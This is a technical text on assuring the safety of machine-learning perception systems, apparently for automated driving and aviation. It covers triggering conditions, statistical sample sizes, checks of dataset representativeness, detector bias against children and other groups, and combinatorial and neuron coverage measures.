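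Finally, the developers record the links from hazard to weakness to attributes to test result. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) recommends linking every root cause in a cause tree to its triggering event, and then to a measurable target for that class of scenario. If SMIRK's developers later change the camera, they can see from this record that they must repeat the low-sun test.

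### How the numbers grow

Low sun and dark clothing are only one combination. If the developers distinguish three kinds of light, dark and light clothing, adults and children, and wet and dry roads, there are 24 combinations, and 299 encounters in each comes to 7,176. Adding three kinds of surroundings raises the total to 21,528. Paterson and colleagues' table of conditions for stop signs has 1,728 combinations, which would need 516,672 encounters at 299 each.

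Even these totals are too low to support a claim that every combination meets the limit. Each test has up to a 5% chance of passing a system it should fail, and these chances add up. Patel and Jung advise dividing the permitted error by the number of results the argument relies on. With 24 combinations, each then needs 615 encounters, or 14,760 in total.

Spreading 299 encounters over all 24 combinations requires less data, but gives only about 12 in each. Suppose the system misses one pedestrian in ten in a single combination and none elsewhere. If all combinations are equally common, its overall miss rate is 0.4%, within the limit, and it has a 29% chance of passing without a single miss. If it passes, the claim about the average would be true, but the test would not reveal the weak combination.

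Combinations of conditions matter because the same disturbance can be harmless in one scene and dangerous in another. *When and How Severely* (2026) examines driving models that turn camera images into a planned path. A single limit on sensor noise for all scenarios was stricter than necessary in four of six driving scenarios. Developers who set a separate limit for each scenario could use the system more widely, but would have to test each one separately.

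### Published lists and tests based on them

Developers can start from existing research. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) reviews research on cameras, laser scanners (lidar) and radar. The outside disturbances it collects include the following.

| Sensor | Examples of outside disturbances |
|---|---|
| Camera | Glare, sudden changes of light, raindrops, bad weather |
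| Lidar | Fog, rain, snow, dust, surfaces that absorb light, beams from other lidars |
| Radar | Reflections that produce ghost objects, interference from other radars, water or dust on the sensor |

Possenti and colleagues also released software that adds 94 kinds of disturbance to recordings (41 for cameras, 27 for lidar and 26 for radar) at four levels of severity. It labels each affected image or scan, so a developer can compare a detector's results with and without the disturbance. They give only visual examples and do not measure how many objects a detector misses. Their collection also includes broken, badly calibrated and wrongly programmed sensors, but these fall under ISO 26262, and only the outside disturbances count as triggering conditions.

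Other lists are shorter because the available data limits them. In *Discovery of Perception Performance Limiting Triggering Conditions in Automated Driving* (2023), experts proposed factors that might make a lidar detector miss objects. The researchers kept six, partly based on which labels their data had. These were hidden objects, objects cut off at the edge of view, weather, road condition, light and reflections. They linked the factors in a probabilistic network in which, for example, weather affects road condition, which affects reflections, which affect the number of missed objects.

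Deriving a data requirement can also reveal the need for a new kind of label. *What's Really Different with AI?* (2025) describes a pedestrian hidden behind parked vehicles. The car cannot predict what the hidden person will do, and its specification does not mention hidden areas. The training data must therefore contain labelled hidden areas, so annotators must mark places where nobody is visible but someone could be standing. Adding more pedestrian images would not meet this requirement.

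It is easy to lose track of the hazard when deriving data requirements from a triggering condition. Abbaspour and colleagues first describe shadows that a camera system mistakes for obstacles, which could make a car brake for nothing. When they return to the example in a case study, strong shadows hide a pedestrian, which could make the car fail to brake. They propose adding simulated shadow scenes to the test set, but testing for the first hazard requires scenes of empty roads with shadows, and testing for the second requires scenes of people in shadow.

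Patel and Jung treated distance and rain as possible triggering conditions for their car detector and measured the effects on real recordings. Wrong detections made up 34% of all detections at short range and 76% at long range in one dataset, and 19% and 51% in another. The detector's uncertainty estimate also separated right from wrong detections less well at long range. Showing that an uncertainty threshold works on nearby cars would therefore be weak evidence that it works on distant ones, so the test set needs enough distant cars.

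### What a list leaves out

A list of triggering conditions contains only what the people who wrote it thought of. *Safety of the Intended Functionality Concept Integration into a Validation Tool Suite* states that the real world has an infinite number of triggering conditions, which people can't cover by hand. Automated searches extend the list, but only to conditions the simulator can reproduce. In *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026), software generates obstacle layouts and flags a layout as an area 3 scenario if a simulated vehicle breaks its safety limits there. The software can vary features such as clutter and narrow passages, but this kind of search won't find a problem with glare unless the simulator reproduces glare.

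An estimated failure rate can be far too low if a triggering condition is unlisted. Werling and colleagues describe a car that brakes if at least two of three sensors detect a pedestrian. In 1,000 encounters, the sensors miss 0, 1 and 2 pedestrians respectively. If their misses are independent, the car fails to react in about 1.1 of every 100,000 encounters. But low sun might completely blind the sensor with no recorded misses, and none of the 1,000 encounters might have taken place in low sun. In that condition, the car would fail to react whenever either of the other two sensors missed the pedestrian. This would happen in about 0.5% of encounters, roughly 450 times the earlier rate.

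The conditions that people notice may also differ from those that affect the network. Patel and Jung counted a recording as rain if its description contained the word "rain", which may refer only to a wet road. In the rain recordings, wrong detections rose from 33% to 42% of all detections. But these recordings also came from different places with different traffic, and Patel and Jung do not claim that rain was the cause. SMIRK's detector performed worst on figures that touched the edge of the image, a condition unlikely to appear on a list of weather, light and clothing conditions.

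Developers can test a suspected triggering condition by changing only that condition, for instance by simulating the same pedestrian's walk with a high sun and a low one. They can then vary the clothing and the background. If the missed detections depend on the contrast between the pedestrian's coat and the background, a dark coat against a dark hedge at noon may be just as dangerous as a low sun, and a dataset built around clear evenings would contain no examples of it.

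## Whether the data match the operating domain, and how they are balanced

Developers learn which situations to record from a list of triggering conditions, but not how often each one occurs in use. A dataset can therefore contain night, rain and children in proportions very different from those on the road. To estimate a failure rate, developers need data in the proportions of real use or a correction for the difference, but for training they often prefer other proportions.

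### Fixing a target

A target distribution specifies how often each value of a parameter occurs in operation, for instance that 2% of encounters with pedestrians happen at night. Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems*, rank the sources developers can use to set one. Representative field data comes first, then data from a reference simulation, then a physical argument, and then expert judgement or an existing standard. If none of these is available, developers flag the parameter as undefined and investigate further. They also record the source of each target and why they chose it.

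A physical argument for a target distribution can be quite strong. When two aircraft approach each other at steady speeds, the time left until they are closest falls by one second every second. A recorder running at a fixed rate therefore collects as many samples with 50 seconds left as with 30 or 10, so the target distribution of time left is uniform.

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Measurement of Scenario Suite Representativeness for Autonomous Systems*, suggest traffic surveys and weather archives as sources for road conditions. A weather archive gives the share of hours with rain, but the relevant figure for a pedestrian detector is the share of pedestrian encounters that happen in rain, which may be lower if people stay indoors.

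### Three ways to measure a mismatch

To compare a dataset with its target, developers divide the parameter's range into bins. Let p_i be the share of samples that the target puts in bin i, q_i the share found in the data, and n the number of samples. The chi-squared statistic is

χ² = n Σ (q_i − p_i)² / p_i

If the samples were independent draws from the target, χ² would follow a known distribution, so an implausibly large value is evidence against a match. The cut-off is usually set to give a 5% chance of rejecting data that do follow the target. Each bin should have an expected count n·p_i of at least 5.

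With enough data, the χ² test nearly always rejects, because it tests for any difference from the target, however small. Suppose the target is an even split between two bins and the data split 50.1 to 49.9. With 10,000 samples, χ² is 0.04, far below the cut-off of 3.84. With 1.97 million samples, it is 7.9, and the test rejects the data even though the imbalance is negligible in practice.

The Kullback-Leibler divergence measures the size of the difference instead:

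D = Σ p_i ln(p_i / q_i)

It is zero when the data match the target exactly. An empty bin would make it infinite, so Stefani and colleagues give every empty bin a share of one in a million. Cramér's V also measures size, by removing the sample size from chi-squared:

V = √(χ² / n)

They rate a parameter's match as good or better if D is below 0.15 and V is below 0.20, and as failing if D reaches 0.50 or V reaches 0.40.

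The two measures behave differently when, for example, the target is 98% day and 2% night and two datasets miss it in opposite directions.

| Share of night in the data | D | V |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.21 (moderate) | 1.64 (fail) |
| None | 0.18 (moderate) | 0.14 (good) |

Cramér's V is very poor for the dataset with too much night, because the formula divides by the small target share, but good for the dataset with no night. Someone assessing a pedestrian detector would probably prefer the first dataset, because they can correct its results for the excess but can learn nothing about night from the second. Stefani and colleagues guard against this by requiring at least one sample in every bin before they look at D or V.

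### Collision avoidance with assumed targets

Stefani and colleagues, at the German Aerospace Center, tried the method on two experimental neural networks that advise pilots how to avoid another aircraft. VCAS advises climbing or descending, and HCAS advises turning. The data were 1.97 million rows from near-collisions simulated in the team's earlier work. They set the targets using expert judgement and engineering assumptions, and used 100 bins for each parameter except the intruder's speed, which had 20.

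| Parameter | Assumed target | Bins filled | D | V as printed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCAS: relative altitude | Normal | 89.65% | 1.04 (fail) | 0.168 (good) |
| VCAS: own vertical speed | Normal | 64.35% | 1.55 (fail) | 0.236 (moderate) |
| VCAS: time to closest approach | Uniform | 100% | 0.0002 (excellent) | 0.001 (excellent) |
| HCAS: distance to intruder | Uniform | 100% | 0.024 (excellent) | 0.021 (excellent) |
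| HCAS: bearing | Uniform | 99.41% | 1.12 (fail) | 0.278 (moderate) |
| HCAS: relative heading | Uniform | 95.29% | 1.16 (fail) | 0.556 (fail) |
| HCAS: intruder's speed | Uniform | 100% | 0.044 (excellent) | 0.020 (excellent) |
| HCAS: time to closest approach | Uniform | 100% | 0.002 (excellent) | 0.006 (excellent) |

The chi-squared test was not useful. The team tried it on the time to closest approach in VCAS, which should be almost uniform because of how the simulations ran. The test rejected the match by many orders of magnitude at every number of bins they tried, largely because there were so many rows. The rows are also successive moments of the same encounters, so they are not independent samples, which the test requires.

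Relative altitude shows why counting filled bins is not enough. The samples fell in almost 90% of the bins, but most were within 500 feet of the other aircraft's altitude, while the assumed normal distribution extended towards 2,800 feet on either side. Stefani and colleagues accept that this assumption is partly to blame for the failing grade, since realistic encounters do concentrate at small differences in altitude.

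The good grade from Cramér's V for relative altitude is doubtful. With natural logarithms and the one-in-a-million floor, a divergence of 1.04 requires a V of at least 0.28 by the formula above, but the printed value is 0.168. Stefani and colleagues describe V as normalised by the degrees of freedom (the number of bins minus one) as well as the sample size, and an extra division by √99 would explain the discrepancy. Without that division, V for relative altitude would be about 1.7, a clear fail, and the grade for distance to the intruder would drop from excellent to moderate.

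The team adapted the grading thresholds from general statistical conventions and does not present them as regulatory limits. It wants stricter limits for parameters that matter more for safety but has not yet set any. The largest possible V grows with the number of bins, so a limit of 0.20 means something different with 20 bins than with 100.

Another weakness is in the operating domain itself. Stefani and colleagues allowed only one value for the aircraft's own speed, 865 feet per second, because the simulations never varied it. Comparing the data with that domain therefore cannot show that other speeds are missing.

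The method also treats one parameter at a time. If 20% of a detector's recordings should be in rain and 20% at night, a dataset can meet both targets without including any rainy nights. Images are harder to check because much of what affects a detector is not a parameter. EASA accepts tests such as chi-squared for quantities like altitude or image brightness, but warns that they may be too shallow for images, since nobody can list every possible background. As one alternative, it describes a function that estimates how probable it is that a dataset came from the operating domain. Developers would check that the function gives high values for data known to belong to the domain and low values for data known not to. EASA also wants them to set requirements for the technique before choosing it, so that they don't pick one because their data pass.

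### Specifying how conditions occur together

Nobody can write down by hand how often every combination of weather, road and traffic occurs. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, proposes calculating these joint frequencies from simpler information. He adds probabilities to an ontology, a structured description of the things that can occur in the domain and their attributes. He calls the result a probabilistically extended ontology, and his main example is a self-driving train.

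The engineer enters how often each value occurs on its own, such as the share of time with snow, and then describes how the attributes depend on one another. An algorithm finds a joint distribution that keeps all the separate frequencies and follows the dependencies as closely as possible. Suppose it snows 5% of the time and is cold 20% of the time. If the two were independent, it would snow in warm weather 4% of the time. Once the engineer rules out snow in warm weather, the only possible joint distribution is 5% cold with snow, 15% cold without snow and 80% warm without snow.

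With more values, the separate frequencies and the rule no longer determine a single joint distribution, so the algorithm has to select one. For a looser link, such as temperature following the time of day, it selects the distribution that stays closest to a curve drawn by the engineer. A noise setting controls how closely the distribution follows the curve. Engineers choose the curve and noise setting by judgement, so two of them could enter the same weather records and get different frequencies for fog at dawn.

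The main benefit is that the assumptions are written down, so a customer or an assessor can dispute them. Developers can also draw test cases from the model in the right proportions, compare training data with it, or recalculate old test results for a different mix of conditions. Wiesbrock used several placeholder figures in the railway example, including uniform distributions where he had no data, and has not yet compared the approach with conventional testing on a concrete AI system.

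### Situations that the collection leaves out

Field data come first in the order of sources, but they can be misleading when the chance of recording an event depends on the event itself. Gopinath, Bosch and Olsson (2026), in *Rethinking Data Quality for AI-Driven Systems*, interviewed 16 practitioners from nine organisations, most of them in the car industry. One, who managed a product that analyses data from vehicle fleets, explained that the most severe crashes destroy the car's recording hardware, so no data survive. A team could study 10,000 crashes and believe it understood crashes while "lacking the 10% most important crashes", which account for 95% of the fatal accidents.

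Those percentages are one interviewee's description, not a measurement, but the mechanism is clear. If the missing tenth contains 95% of the fatal accidents, the 10,000 recorded crashes contain only 5% of them. Collecting another 10,000 in the same way would leave that share unchanged. Giving severe crashes more weight wouldn't help either, because the data contain so few of them.

If the target distribution comes from the same recorders as the data, comparing the two will not reveal what the recorders miss. Checking SMIRK's images against the simulator's own catalogue had the same problem. To find these omissions, developers need a source that is incomplete for different reasons, such as police or hospital records.

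Ordinary decisions about where and when to drive have similar effects. Another practitioner described training data drawn too heavily from some regions, which biased the driving model towards one direction. A test crew that works office hours will encounter few schoolchildren and hardly any people walking home from a bar.

### Training on one mix and estimating on another

Training usually minimises the average error over the training images. If only 2% of those images show night, errors on them have little effect on the average, so developers often add night images or count each one several times. They experiment to find a proportion that produces a network that meets its requirements, and this need not match the proportion of night driving on the road.

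Test sets often overrepresent difficult cases too. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues built an artificial suite of 1,600 driving scenarios in which they multiplied the weight of bad weather by 1.4, urban roads by 1.3 and night by 1.25. Testers then have to reweight the results to match the conditions of use.

Suppose a detector misses 1% of pedestrians by day and 5% by night, and 2% of encounters in use are at night. Its miss rate in use is

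0.98 × 1% + 0.02 × 5% = 1.08%

On a test set that is one quarter night, the same detector scores

0.75 × 1% + 0.25 × 5% = 2.0%

The tester can calculate the 1.08% from this test set by measuring day and night separately and weighting the results by the operational profile, the probability of each kind of situation in real use.

Testing more night cases makes the estimate of the overall miss rate only slightly less precise. If 200 of 10,000 independent encounters are at night, the same share as in real use, the standard error of the night miss rate is about 1.5 percentage points, which is large for a rate of 5%. If 2,500 are at night, it falls to 0.44 points, while the standard error of the weighted overall rate rises only from 0.10 to 0.11 points.

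The mix of day and night data can change which of two detectors looks better. Suppose a second version misses 0.9% by day and 8% by night. It misses 2.7% on the test set, more than the first version's 2.0%, but 1.04% in use, slightly less than the first version's 1.08%. A developer who looked only at the average weighted for use would choose the second version, which is much more dangerous at night. The developer needs the average to judge overall risk, and also a separate limit on the miss rate at night.

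Wiesbrock sets out the conditions for weighting back when recalculating old results. Testers need labels detailed enough to put every test case in its category, and the failure rate should be about the same throughout each category. They also need results for every category that occurs in use. If dense fog makes up 1% of use and nobody tested in it, the overall failure rate could be up to one percentage point higher than the rate calculated from the other categories.

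The weights are estimates too. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues combine a prior belief about each category with counts from operation. If the belief is worth n₀ observations and puts a share y in the category, and k of n recorded trips fall there, the estimated share is

(n₀ y + k) / (n₀ + n)

They vary n₀, the weight given to the prior, from 5 to 20 to see how much the estimate depends on it. With a prior of 2% night trips and a log of 40 trips, 3 of them at night, the estimated share of night trips ranges from 5.7% to 6.9%, which would put the detector's miss rate between 1.23% and 1.28%. This range covers only uncertainty about how much to trust the prior. Chance variation in 40 trips is much larger. A 95% confidence interval for 3 out of 40 runs from about 1.6% to 20%, which would put the miss rate between 1.06% and 1.8%.

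Their example shows how easily such a check can become circular. They report that the suite of 1,600 scenarios differs from the estimated conditions of use by less than 0.5%, even though it gives extra weight to difficult conditions. But the operational counts in the calculation appear to be those of the suite itself. If so, a close match was guaranteed. They plan to address the dependence between the suite and the estimate in later work.

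### People whom detectors miss more often

An average can also hide a difference between groups of people. If children make up 5% of encounters and a detector misses them 20 percentage points more often than it misses adults, the overall miss rate is only one point above the rate for adults.

*Bias Behind the Wheel* (2023) compared eight pedestrian detectors and found that, on average, they missed children 20 percentage points more often than adults. The difference was about three points wider at night than by day. *Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms* (2019) found higher miss rates for children in 82% of the detection methods it covered, including all of the 24 best. Most methods also missed women more often than men, but that difference was not statistically significant.

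The results for skin tone are less clear. In *Bias Behind the Wheel* the average difference between darker-skinned and lighter-skinned people was only 0.44 points. None of the four detectors designed for pedestrians showed a significant difference, but three of the four general object detectors showed significant differences of 2.2 to 3.9 points. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (2025) cites other work in which detectors missed people with darker skin more often.

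For children, the 2019 comparison gives two explanations, which call for different remedies. The first is that random street images contain few children because many are in school during working hours, even though under-15s were 18% of the French population in 2018. More images of children would help with that. The second is that children are harder to detect because they are small and they run, play and bend down. More images might then help less, and the developers might need a better camera or a lower speed near schools.

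One way to separate the effect of size from that of other attributes is to compare groups of people who appear at the same size in the image. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* does this for pedestrians in different poses, checking whether differences in miss rate persist when their bounding boxes are equally tall. If children were still missed more often than adults of the same height in pixels, size alone could not explain the difference.

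Whatever the cause, Wiesbrock argues that the limit must hold for each group. In his example, a system is allowed to miss at most one person in 100 million. It misses one light-skinned person in 10 billion and two dark-skinned people in 100 million. With equal numbers of each, the average roughly meets the limit, but the system misses dark-skinned people at twice the permitted rate and 200 times as often as light-skinned people.

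A separate test for each group also needs its own mix of conditions. Children are out more in the afternoon than late at night, and more often near schools than beside fast roads. If testers used the same mix of light and places for children as for adults, the measured miss rate for children would not apply to the times and streets where cars meet them.

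## Coverage of situations

A dataset with every condition in the right proportion can still lack a combination of them, such as a child at night. Developers look for such gaps by measuring coverage, which is the share of a defined list of situations or combinations of conditions that appears in the data.

The idea of coverage comes from software testing, where code coverage is the share of a program that the tests have run. The most demanding version used in aviation is modified condition/decision coverage. Testers must make every decision in the code produce every possible outcome, and show that each condition in a decision can change its outcome on its own. According to *Autonomous Systems*, a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, this testing typically takes up 85% to 90% or more of the software budget.

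Code coverage is almost useless for testing a neural network. The program that runs a network mostly multiplies and adds, and it performs the same operations for every image. Running the network on one picture of an empty road executes nearly all of the code without testing whether the network can find a pedestrian.

### Boxes to tick

In *Situation coverage*, Alexander, Hawkins and Rae (2015) proposed measuring how much of the outside world the tests cover. (This is Heather Hawkins, not the Hawkins of the AMLAS method.) Developers choose some features of a situation, divide each into values, and count how many of the values and combinations occur in the tests.

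The example is a simulated self-driving car at a junction. Roads can leave the junction in four directions, which gives 15 possible shapes. The car may meet another car, a bicycle, a lorry or a pedestrian. There are 19 items to cover if the tests only have to include each shape and each road user once, and 60 if they have to include every road user at every shape.

Using boxes assumes that the system behaves the same way, or at least fails the same way, in every situation in a box. Alexander and colleagues call this the uniformity hypothesis and show how it could be wrong. A car that times its turn to match a lorry's might not allow for the extra time the lorry needs to clear the junction. This failure would appear only if the two vehicles came from particular directions at particular moments. The 60 boxes do not distinguish directions or timing, so testers could cover all of them without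 seeing the failure.

A team must also decide when a box counts as ticked. Alexander and colleagues prefer to tick one only if the car actually meets the lorry at the junction, not just if both are somewhere on the map. They had simulated tests in mind, but the same problem arises with recorded images. An image tagged "child" may show a child on a distant pavement. A team checking data for SMIRK, the simulated emergency braking system, might count only children within the 50 metres where the limit on missed pedestrians applies.

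One argument for the method is that listing situations is an indirect way to design tests, so testers are less likely to repeat the assumptions of the system's designers. That depends on where the list comes from. SMIRK's images and list of pedestrians share one source, so every box for pedestrian type would have been ticked. Alexander and colleagues say a safety argument needs a reason to believe the boxes divide the world usefully. They suggest basing that reason on past trouble with similar systems, a general model of how such robots work, or a step-by-step breakdown of the environment. An analysis of triggering conditions can also supply features.

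### Pairs, triples and larger combinations

Suppose developers describe every image by ten features, such as light, weather, clothing and distance, and divide each into five values. The number of combinations of t features is

C(n, t) × vᵗ

where n is the number of features, v is the number of values, and C(n, t) is the number of ways to choose t features out of n.

| Features combined | Calculation | Combinations | Lower limit on images needed |
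|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 × 5 | 50 | 5 |
| 2 | 45 × 25 | 1,125 | 25 |
| 3 | 120 × 125 | 15,000 | 125 |
| 6 | 210 × 15,625 | 3,281,250 | 15,625 |
| 10 | 1 × 9,765,625 | 9,765,625 | 9,765,625 |

The number of images is so much smaller because each image contains 45 pairs and 120 triples. The last column gives the minimum if no combination repeats until all have appeared. This is impossible for pairs drawn from ten five-valued features, so the true minimum there is a little above 25.

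Pairwise coverage is the share of the 1,125 pairs that the data contain. Kuhn, Raunak and Kacker (2021), in *Combinatorial Coverage Difference Measurement*, give an example with four yes/no parameters and 24 possible pairs of values. These four images have the same pattern of coverage:

| Image | Light | Weather | Person | Visibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Day | Dry | Adult | Fully visible |
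| 2 | Day | Rain | Child | Fully visible |
| 3 | Night | Dry | Adult | Partly hidden |
| 4 | Day | Rain | Child | Partly hidden |

The images contain 19 of the 24 pairs, or 79%. The missing pairs are rain at night, a child at night, a fully visible person at night, a child in dry weather and an adult in rain. The images contain only 15 of the 32 triples (47%) and 4 of the 16 full combinations (25%). They cover only 50% of the combinations of weather and person, because children appear only in rain and adults only in dry weather. Since a single overall percentage can hide the worst gap, Kuhn and colleagues also report the lowest coverage of any pair of features.

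Experienced engineers leave such gaps too. Kuhn and colleagues describe an analysis in which tests written by hand by engineers at Bombardier Transportation covered, on average, 78.6% of pairs, 57% of triples and 13% of six-way combinations. A set of nearly 7,500 tests for NASA spacecraft software also missed some pairs.

Driving data leave more gaps, because some conditions are rarer than others. If 2% of encounters with pedestrians happen at night and 5% involve a child, and the two are independent, one encounter in 1,000 involves a child at night. If a tenth of encounters happen in rain, independently of the other two conditions, one in 10,000 involves a child at night in the rain. Developers who want to cover such combinations have to look for them or stage them.

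The percentage also depends on which combinations developers count as possible. They can count only those that appear in any of their datasets, or all those that could occur in use. Kuhn and colleagues illustrate the difference with a driving simulation that includes snow under cloud and dry roads in sunshine, but no snow in sunshine. Under the first count, nothing is missing. The second requires someone to remove impossible combinations from the list, and removing a possible one by mistake can hide a gap.

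One image is enough to count a combination as covered, but it is little evidence about a failure rate. Developers would need 299 independent encounters to support a 1% limit on misses. Collecting that many for every pair of conditions would take at least 25 × 299 = 7,475 encounters, and collecting them for every full combination would take 2.9 billion. Chih-Hong Cheng and colleagues have proposed a measure between these extremes, called projection coverage. Experts weight the conditions by importance, and the data must contain every combination of k conditions at least as often as the weights require.

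### Combinations that are missing from the training data

Developers can also compare two datasets with each other. Lanus, Freeman and colleagues (2021) defined a measure for this. Let Sₜ be the set of t-way combinations in the source data, on which the network trained, and Tₜ the set in the target data, where it will work. The difference is

|Tₜ \ Sₜ| / |Tₜ|

which is the share of the combinations in the target data that the source data lack. It is 0 if the training data contain every combination met in use, and 1 if they contain none. It usually changes when the two datasets swap places.

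In *Measurements to Improve AI/ML Training Data Sets*, Kuhn, Raunak, Kacker and four co-authors apply the measure to networks that look for aircraft in satellite images. A network trained on a dataset of 21,151 images lost accuracy on another of 10,849, but a network trained on the smaller set did not lose accuracy on the larger. Kuhn et al. say the difference in combinations explains this result and could have predicted it. They gave this explanation after the accuracy figures were known, so it is weaker evidence than a prediction would be.

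Cody, Lanus and colleagues ran a more detailed experiment on handwritten digits in *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022). They trained a network on upright digits and tested it on digits turned by 15 to 90 degrees. They described each image by four features: the digit, whether it has a closed loop, how dark the image is, and a region number. The region number came from an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a few numbers and rebuilds the image from them. They reduced those numbers to two and divided the resulting square into 25 regions.

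| Rotation | Accuracy | Upright pairs missing from rotated data | Rotated pairs missing from upright data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 99% | 0% | 0% |
| 15° | 95% | 4% | 7% |
| 30° | 75% | 6% | 5% |
| 45° | 44% | 9% | 10% |
| 60° | 27% | 15% | 7% |
| 75° | 20% | 25% | 7% |
| 90° | 17% | 28% | 9% |

Cody and colleagues emphasise the third column, which rises steadily as accuracy falls. But a developer deciding whether the training data are sufficient needs the fourth column, which measures how much the network will meet that it did not see in training. From 15 degrees onwards, this column stays between 5% and 10% while accuracy falls from 95% to 17%. The measure that matters most for a safety argument therefore did not predict the loss of accuracy here.

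The comparison worked better for picking out difficult images. At 45 degrees, the network classified 49% of images correctly if all their pairs occurred in the training data, but only 18% of images with at least one new pair. At 90 degrees, the figures were 21% and 9%. However, most images had no new pair, so these images produced most of the errors (about 65% at 90 degrees), even though they would all count as covered.

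The result also depended on the choice of features. When the team left out the autoencoder region, coverage and error no longer correlated, because rotating a digit barely changes its darkness and does not change whether it has a loop. Someone who had listed only easily named features would have found nothing wrong. *Metric Learning Improves the Ability of Combinatorial Coverage Metrics to Anticipate Classification Error* (2023) takes the use of learned features further. It computes the difference in a space that a network has learned, and reports that this predicts errors better.

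A missing combination need not cause a failure, as SMIRK's success with children shows. Developers lack evidence wherever there is a coverage gap, and they still have to test what happens there.

### How many features does a failure involve?

Testing pairs or triples of feature values makes sense only if failures come from a few features acting together. If a failure occurred only when eight features had particular values, a test set containing every triple could easily miss it.

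The assumption has good support in ordinary software. Kuhn and colleagues cite a series of studies in which one or two parameters caused most failures, and three or more caused progressively fewer. NIST states that nearly all failures involve no more than six factors, and concludes that testing all five-way to seven-way combinations can provide high assurance. It describes a fatal car crash that resulted from a combination of four factors: a white truck, a brightly lit sky, the truck's height and its angle to the car.

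That crash also shows the difficulty, because the testers would have needed all four factors on their list beforehand, and a list of weather, light and road types does not include the angle of a truck. Testers of ordinary software know its parameters because the software reads them as separate variables, whereas a detector reads pixels. "Rain" and "dark clothing" are people's summaries of those pixels, and an error may depend on something not covered by any such summary, such as the contrast between a coat and a hedge.

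A second difference is that a faulty combination usually makes a conventional program fail every time it occurs. Cody and colleagues point out that the faults of learned systems are not reproducible in this way, so testing a combination once may not be enough. If a detector misses one pedestrian in ten under some combination, a single test has a 90% chance of passing, and ten independent tests have a 35% chance of all passing.

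Direct experiments on whether coverage finds more faults have given mixed results. Hawkins and Alexander (2019), in *Situation Coverage Testing for a Simulated Autonomous Car*, put seven faults into a simple simulated car that had to drive to a target. They described each road map by three distances, such as the distance from the start to the target, and divided each distance into six ranges, giving 216 combinations. One test method ran only maps whose combination had not yet been tested, and the other ran random maps for the same computing time. The first covered about 80% of the combinations and the second 36%, but both found all seven faults.

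Individually, maps chosen for coverage were slightly better than random maps: 27% of them revealed all seven faults, compared with 20% of the random maps. But across test sets with 38% to 68% coverage, coverage accounted for only 17% of the variation in how many runs revealed a fault (r² = 0.17).

Hawkins and Alexander caution against drawing strong conclusions from this result. They had selected faults that were easy to trigger, so random testing could not do much worse than coverage-based testing. The car's software was also immature, and about a third of runs ended in an accident even with no deliberate fault present. They expected coverage to help more with mature software and faults that are harder to trigger. *Systematic Situation Coverage versus Random Situation Coverage for Safety Testing* (Proma and Alexander, 2023) repeated the comparison at a simulated road intersection in varied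 conditions and again found that coverage had no advantage over random tests.

By contrast, in a 2023 comparison by Klück and colleagues, which NIST summarises, tests with three-way combinations found every type of fault in an automated driving system, while random tests did not do so in all experiments. These studies tested the driving of simulated cars, and none shows that a camera detector fails through interactions of only a few features.

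Testers use situation coverage less than other kinds. *Coverage based testing for V&V and Safety Assurance of Self-driving Autonomous Vehicles* (2021) reviewed 26 publications, of which twelve measured coverage of requirements, eight coverage of scenarios (scripted sequences such as a lane change) and six coverage of situations. In *SCALOFT*, Proma, Hodge and Alexander (2025) used situation coverage to generate tests for an autonomous drone in a mine, with software that monitors each flight for safety violations. For image data, NIST lists work by Gladisch and colleagues (2020), who used combinations of environmental features to find gaps in one internal and two public vision datasets and identify which images to collect next.

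### Coverage inside the network

Another group of measures needs no list of features. Of these, neuron coverage is the most similar to code coverage. Each neuron, a small computing unit in the network, outputs a number for each image. Testers choose a threshold and count the neurons whose output exceeds it for at least one test image. If 850 of 1,000 neurons do, neuron coverage is 85%. Later versions count ranges of output values or combinations of neurons in a layer.

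The analogy with code is weak. A line of code that no test has run may contain a mistake. A neuron that stays below the threshold has no separate function that could be wrong, and a neuron may exceed the threshold in a correct detection or a mistaken one. NIST says it is "far from clear" whether neuron coverage is significantly related to correctness and safety.

Cody and colleagues report criticism by Li and others, who found no correlation between these measures and the errors a network makes on natural images. Li and others also argue that when the network's outputs are divided into small ranges, natural images fall in few of them, while adversarial images, altered to fool the network, fall in many. A tester could then raise the score by adding strange images that no camera will record. Cody and colleagues say their digit experiment refutes the first point. But they measured coverage of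 features of the data, and Li and others were criticising coverage of a network's internal layers. The experiment therefore does little to answer their criticism of neuron coverage.

A tester can also measure how well the samples fill a space. The space may consist of physical quantities such as speed and distance, or of an embedding, a list of numbers into which a network converts each image so that similar images lie close together. Stefani and colleagues summarise work by Hirschle on three ways to do this:

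- The convex hull is the smallest region without dents that contains all samples. Four samples in the corners of a square of speeds and distances fill the whole square, and any further sample in the middle adds nothing.
- A sphere around each sample marks the region it covers. The result depends on the radius, and because overlapping spheres count more than once, coverage can exceed 100%.
- Kernel density estimation puts a smooth bump on each sample and adds the bumps up. It shows where the data are thin, and Hirschle found that it coped better with many dimensions.

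An embedding can include variety that nobody has named, as the autoencoder did for rotated digits. But its distances depend on what the network responds to. If the detector's layers barely react to a dark coat against a dark hedge, those images lie next to pictures of an empty hedge, in a region that looks well filled. Using a separate network for the embedding makes this less likely and also helps buyers who can't inspect the detector's layers. Still, nobody can tell from an empty region what to record, so someone has to look at the nearest images and guess.

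### What the European aviation project found

EASA wants applicants to show pairwise coverage of the parameters of the operating domain. It also commissioned a two-year project on how to show that data are complete and representative. Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis carried out the project, and *MLEAP* (Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues, 2024) summarises the results.

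The team broke the question down into more than fifteen factors that influence completeness and representativeness. They grouped the factors under development processes, technical requirements that shape the operating domain, and other requirements on data quality. They used these factors to organise more than 80 references, then selected the methods that seemed applicable and tested as many as possible. They tried each method on a small practice dataset, then on larger datasets they knew well, and finally on three aviation tasks: transcribing air traffic control speech, finding damage on aircraft in photographs, and advising drones how to avoid a collision.

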